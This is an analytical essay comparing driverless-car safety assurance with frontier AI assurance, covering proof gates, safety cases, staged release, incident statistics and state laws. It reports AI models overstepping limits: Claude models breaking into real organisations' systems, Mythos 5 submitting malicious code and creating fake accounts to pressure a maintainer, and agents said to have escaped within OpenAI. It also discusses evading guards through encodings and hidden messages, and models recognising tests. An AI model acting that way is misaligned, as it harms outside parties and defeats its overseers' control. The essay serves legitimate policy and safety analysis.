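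Omohundro, replying below Dickson's essay, agreed with most of its specific points but not with its conclusion. He argued that the known laws of physics completely describe everything in ordinary human experience. That argument doesn't address Dickson's point about data, which matters more for cars. Knowing the physics of friction is not enough to determine how icy the next bend is. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly admit that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

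Another commenter asked how anyone would state the requirement. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

When another commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. That aim is more modest because it requires proofs about locks, chips and networks instead of the AI. It also avoids an older doubt held by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes. Goertzel thought nobody could prove in advance that a general AI would keep to its original goal, except in the case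 of an imaginary design that needed an infeasible amount of computing power.

### How AI models differ from cars

"Do not collide" is a short rule, and a collision is a physical event that instruments can detect. Defining when a car causes a collision is harder, but Mobileye's engineers knew what they were trying to define. No comparably short rule exists for an AI model that answers questions from the public.

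Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what they do. A list of household chemicals that react dangerously will protect one reader and help another hurt somebody. The rule could instead forbid advice that the model believes is harmful, but this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A simpler substitute, such as a ban on certain topics, might work well in ordinary use and then fail when a capable system optimises for it. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles to specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical.

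A general AI system also operates in a much larger environment than a car does. Given the limits of its brakes and engine, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will be somewhere within a stretch of about 5.5 metres one second later, so a verifier can consider every possible position. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way, by making the proof hold for every behaviour in a set. But people might do so many different things with a chatbot's answer that a proof covering all of them would leave the chatbot able to say almost nothing. A robotaxi company can exclude ice from its operational design domain, but the developer of a general model has less room to exclude requests because it sells the model on its ability to handle almost any of them.

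Some users also look for failures on purpose. In the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a commenter noted that a model can write its answer in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. A program guarding the model would have to decode this and every other encoding the model could use. Manheim replied that the guard could reject anything unintelligible.

Messages hidden in normal-looking text are harder to block. Dalrymple thought it might be feasible to limit such leaks to about one bit per sentence. This would stop a model from smuggling out a gigabyte of data, but 1,000 sentences could still leak 1,000 bits, which is enough for three 256-bit encryption keys.

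Only the verifier has become much easier to build. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, reports that engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the operating-system core that Duggirala cited. That is about 340 lines per person per year. ARIA also cites a 2025 test of off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 specifications. Given only the specification, the models produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus/Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. By late 2026, AI was writing machine-checked proofs of major theorems.

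Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small, separate program can check every step. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker with 300 lines of code. Finding proofs is therefore a much smaller obstacle now than it was in the 2010s, when carmakers would have had to hire scarce specialists to find them.

Carmakers mainly lacked reliable perception, accurate braking rates and agreed rules for driving. Finding proofs was a smaller problem. Mobileye's engineers had managed without automatic provers, and the BMW's computer ran its checks fast enough for a moving car. An AI that writes proofs could repeat the mathematics after every software update, but it can't supply the perception, braking rates or rules. The lack of a specification is an even bigger problem for a general AI model.

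### Tasks small enough for a proof gate

A proof gate is more practical where engineers have built the environment themselves and can write the requirement in a few lines. Advocates of proof suggest several such tasks:

- **Access rules.** Nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this quite easy to specify.
- **Cryptographic code.** An encryption library computes exactly what its published standard defines.
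- **AI chips.** A chip works only in permitted places, or only until a set date.
- **DNA synthesisers.** A machine cannot make any sequence on a list of known pathogens.

The last of these works only because it relies on a list. Proving that an unfamiliar sequence is harmless would take an understanding of biology that nobody has. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that a proposal of this sort would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomed the use of AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

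A compression program shows how such a gate might operate. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how the team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate zlib into Lean. Virtually every computer contains this compression library. The team proved that, for every file x,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent rewrite the library to make it faster, and releases a new version only if the agent proves this equation. The checker accepts or rejects the proof automatically, so the company can rely on the equation without reading the code or trusting the agent. The world model is simple because a file is a string of bits and the programming language has an exact definition, so there is no equivalent of ice as long as the computer works correctly.

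The company still has to think about the specification, because a program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies the equation but compresses nothing. Requiring every compressed file to be smaller wouldn't fix this, since no program can shrink all files and still recover each one exactly. The company would have to measure compression and speed with ordinary tests on sample files.

The equation also covers only files that the program itself has compressed. An attacker might send a corrupt file designed to fill the computer's memory when someone opens it. To prevent this, the company could also require a proof that the decompressor never uses more than a fixed amount of memory on any input.

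ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. The rest comes from attacks that depend on methods such as tricking employees, which a proof about the code cannot stop. ARIA also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the assumptions about attackers may leave out real methods of attack. Its teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week goes to reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

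## Safety cases, restricted release and incident reporting for frontier AI

By late 2026 frontier AI had safety cases, restricted releases and incident-reporting laws. It had no equivalent of California's robotaxi permit, which has published conditions and can be withdrawn by an authority. Of the methods used for cars, the safety case is the easiest to apply to AI. Limits on use are harder to enforce because a language model's permitted uses can't be marked on a map like a robotaxi's service area. Crash statistics eventually gave the best evidence that Waymo's cars were safe, but there is no good equivalent for the worst harms that AI might do.

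### The argument that a model is not capable enough

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a developer write a safety case before each major decision about a model, such as whether to release it. Someone independent would review the case, and a board or regulator would then decide. Like a safety case for a car, the case would also state the conditions under which its argument holds.

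Their example is a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Experts name the abilities that would make it dangerous, and tests show that the model falls short of them. Because people find better ways to use a model after its release, the developer adds a margin for a year of such improvements and for some further training. Once these have used up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

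Nobody could check that objective by waiting, so confidence in it depends entirely on the argument. By the reasoning used for driverless miles, it would take 30 million years without such an event to be 95 per cent confident. A hundred robotaxis build up hours a hundred times as fast as one, but running more copies of the model wouldn't shorten the wait, because the limit applies to all copies together.

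For more dangerous models, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to establish either reliably. They also noted that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work in older industries, although most practitioners think they do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. They also sketched a "control" case, in which the developer argues that its safeguards would work even if the model tried to get round them.

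*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique from the University of York, found a gap in the cyberattack template. The template offers evidence for one claim, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. If a model fails all 50 exercises in a hacking test, for example, the developer still has to explain why it would also fail against a real company's network, with more time, better tools and help from a skilled person.

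Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI developers make the safety case. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to design decisions that made a crash unlikely, and they treat tests as only one part of the evidence. AI developers have mostly made their argument at the end, when they have a finished model and have found nothing seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start before training, for example with training methods that make the model learn less about making weapons, and to continue until the developer retires the model. They warn that it may otherwise become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision the company has already made.

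They also question whether supporters of AI safety cases can cite the long use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power as a precedent. If AI developers adopt the name but leave out the hazard analysis and the work done during design, that experience is not evidence for their approach. Waymo's release criteria do cover hazard analysis.

### Hazards without an environment

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compared AI safety frameworks with the way engineers develop aircraft controls. Rushby is the formal methods specialist who wanted computers to check the logic of safety cases. They describe eight steps:

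1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system should do in it.
3. Identify the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system works.
7. Verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Put the whole argument together.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a verification failure, even though that step consists mainly of code reviews, testing and automated analysis, with very little formal proof. They trace the accidents to the fifth step and sometimes to earlier ones. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Waymo's school-bus and flood recalls may have had a similar cause.

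Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal to require proofs for advanced AI, explicitly covers only the first, fourth and seventh steps. Bloomfield and Rushby thought it left out the most difficult and failure-prone steps.

The first five steps require a known environment. A company that sells access to a general model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to mark homework or to run a chemical plant. The US Federal Aviation Administration avoids this problem by certifying aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that the companies building applications must carry out these steps, and that model developers should ask which general claims about a model would help them. A hospital that uses a model only to draft appointment letters can list what might go wrong, and can have another program check each date against its calendar. This part of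 the car makers' approach carries over best, but it covers only one application at a time.

The sixth and seventh steps are also hard because nobody understands in detail how a large learned model works. Developers therefore test it from the outside, for example by hiring people to try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that such methods "deliver very low confidence", and that AI evaluation lacks theories for inferring behaviour in use from test results. They preferred to surround the model with separately checked guards, like the runtime monitors in cars. Apart from Guaranteed Safe AI, they found no sign of this in the company and national frameworks they examined. Developers planned instead to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

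AI companies have since added some safeguards around their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes programs that monitor the work Claude models do inside the company, sandboxes that cut a model off from other systems, and classifiers that block some of its actions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

The misalignment section of Anthropic's report is close to a safety case. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

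METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but asked only for minor changes.

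Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

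METR thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Similarly, an inspector might doubt a driverless car's cameras and planner but approve it because it cannot go faster than 5 km/h. That would be a good reason, but it would no longer apply if someone fitted a faster motor.

Showing that a model's abilities are limited is also becoming harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.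 METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

Tests of a frontier model are less reliable than tests of a car because a model, unlike a car, may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about the evidence for Claude Opus 4.6.

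Outside reviewers have gained better access since then. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team (Akinai 2026, in Japanese). Publication is still restricted. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let the evaluators state their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but other researchers cannot check METR's reasoning without the evidence.

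Outside review also depends partly on the company's choices. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust helping to govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing safety cases is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it's hard to tell whether its training only taught it to pass the test. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own procedure, but not whether the procedure measured the right thing. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can work out what a standard should contain.

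### Staged access as an operational design domain

A developer can limit a model much as an operational design domain (ODD) limits a car. It can offer the model first to its own staff, then to selected customers and finally to everyone. It can also restrict which tasks the model accepts, which computer systems the model can reach and how much each account can use it. Experience at one stage can inform the decision about the next, as with Waymo's move from the suburbs to the city centre.

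Waymo's software enforces its geographical limit by comparing a destination with a map, but an AI model's limits often depend on the purpose of a request. Suppose a developer allows its model to look for security holes only in software that the user owns. The owner and a thief with a stolen copy could type the same words. The thief could also lie about owning the program, or divide the job into small requests that look harmless. A classifier that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden cannot reliably tell these users apart, so it will block some owners and let some thieves through.

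Usage limits help only if users cannot bypass them. Suppose each attempt to defeat a safeguard has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Someone with one account limited to 100 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while someone with 30 such accounts has a 95 per cent chance.

The limits can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block requests about chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Somebody would probably have noticed a robotaxi driving outside its approved district for that long.

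A model can also cross a boundary by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The intended domain contained only simulated computers, and no separate barrier kept the models inside it.

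In another case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, which published its own investigation in October, said no harm resulted.

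In all these cases, testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is standard when measuring what a model can do. The most hazardous use may therefore happen before release, without the safeguards that will protect the public. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe likewise happened during a test drive.

Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger either. Unlike a robotaxi kept in its depot, a model on its developer's computers may still be connected to everyone else's. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents broke loose within OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July.

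A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls, much as Waymo can recall its fleet. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or someone steals them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's classifier, usage limits or monitoring.

### Statistics without miles

Waymo's safety record depends on miles driven and a comparison with human drivers, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a general AI model.

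The incident rate from Anthropic's search for break-ins depended heavily on which transcripts were counted. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It then discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, and searched about 481 million, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It found only the same four, or one in 120 million. The rate fell because the second search covered far more transcripts, not because the models had become safer. In the British test, by contrast, about one run in five went wrong.

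Researchers count car crashes in different ways too, but the differences largely cancel out only when there is a human crash rate to compare against.

Some uses of AI have a human baseline. For example, a company could compare a model's mistakes in answering customers' questions with those of its staff. For help with weapons or cyberattacks, the baseline would have to be the attacks that would have happened without the model. Researchers can run trials in which only some volunteers have a model's help with a difficult biological task. These trials measure how much the model adds to people's abilities, but not how many people will want to use it for harm.

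A good safety record is less informative when the main risk is a rare disaster. Two systems could each cause an average of one death a year, the first through separate accidents that kill one person at a time and the second through a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. After ten years, the first will have caused about ten deaths, while the second has a 99 per cent chance of having caused no deaths, so a regulator who looked only at the records would almost certainly prefer the second.

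Deliberate misuse also makes past performance less useful for predicting a frontier model's safety than a robotaxi's. Few people try to make a robotaxi crash, so its past crash rate is a fair guide to next month's. An attacker looks for the rare request that defeats a model's safeguards, and can repeat or share it once it works. A billion harmless conversations provide little evidence of how long that search will take.

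Copies of a model also share its faults, just as Waymo's cars shared the one that sent them into closed freeway lanes. Bloomfield and Rushby point to a similar danger in the way companies distribute updates, and cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024. A thousand copies of a model that work for a day without trouble aren't independent trials, and if they all have the same undiscovered fault and the event that triggers it hasn't happened yet, they provide little more evidence than one copy would.

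Statistics work much better for common harms. If a model held a billion conversations a day and seriously misled a user in one of every million, it would do so 1,000 times a day. Researchers could measure that rate by sampling a modest share of conversations, and compare it before and after an update. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such minor risks may become intolerable at scale, and criticise AI safety frameworks for concentrating on catastrophes. The experience with cars is most useful for these everyday failures, which frontier safety cases mostly leave out.

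### Reports, audits and a sudden withdrawal

California has much more power over Waymo's cars than over AI models. The cars need a permit, and the state barred them from freeways in November. California's AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need a permit to release a model.

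New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will face Cotra's problem unless researchers agree on better measurements by then.

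| Regime | Before release | After release | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV, driverless cars | Permit, test miles, safety case | Incident reports, continuing limits | The DMV can restrict or withdraw the permit |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 15 days | No permit to withdraw |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration, published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | No permit to withdraw; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
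| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | No permit required | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No permit to withdraw |
| US government, since June 2026 | Voluntary early access for officials, up to 30 days | No published rules | The Commerce Department has used export controls |

A reporting deadline helps little until the developer knows about the incident. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape only at the end of July, about two months after it began. When a robotaxi hits someone, there is usually a witness, an emergency call and a damaged car, but the victim of a break-in by a model may not know that anything happened, and the only record may be one transcript among millions.

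The state laws also let developers decide much of what they promise in their frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaints that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and that its separate compliance framework had no binding rules for internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also criticised a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. The SELF DRIVE Act has prompted a similar dispute over whether states may keep stricter rules for cars than those Congress sets.

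The federal government has shown that it can remove a model quickly. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials early access to the most capable models, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

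After June, AI developers knew who could stop a release but not what they had to show to proceed. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). An AI developer cannot write a safety case for a condition it hasn't seen, whereas Waymo can dispute or satisfy the DMV's freeway order because the order names the fault the company must fix.

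### Two readings of the history of cars

One reading of this history is encouraging. Companies started in easy places, regulators kept the power to intervene, and the cars now injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets, although nobody proved them safe. The freeway order came before anyone had been hurt in a closed lane. AI developers and testers have also learned from incidents. The UK AI Security Institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

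The other reading is that this worked only because each failure was small, visible and correctable. A car can hit only the people near it. A crash is hard to miss, and the company can update the fleet's software or take the cars off the road. A model that helps somebody make a pathogen could harm people far away, and investigators might never learn that it had helped. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example of irreversible harm, and a developer likewise could not recall a stolen copy of a model's weights.

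This second reading understates the risk from cars, since the failures in the closed lanes stayed small partly by luck. It also understates how well a developer can investigate some AI failures. No one can rerun the Tempe crash on the same road with the same pedestrian, but Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for unreported incidents, and the British institute could replay its scenario with one detail changed.

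Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging how far the analogy with autonomous vehicles holds by asking how much harm a bad release decision could do before anyone detected it, and whether they could then recover. If a model drafts letters and a clerk reads them before posting, the clerk can catch a mistake the same day. Staged release and monitoring suit that use about as well as they suit cars. They protect much less well against a model that could help with an attack on a power grid, because the first clear evidence of failure might be the attack itself.

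The same general model may be able to do both jobs. A developer that releases it for the letters also makes it available for the attack, unless restrictions on its use prevent this.
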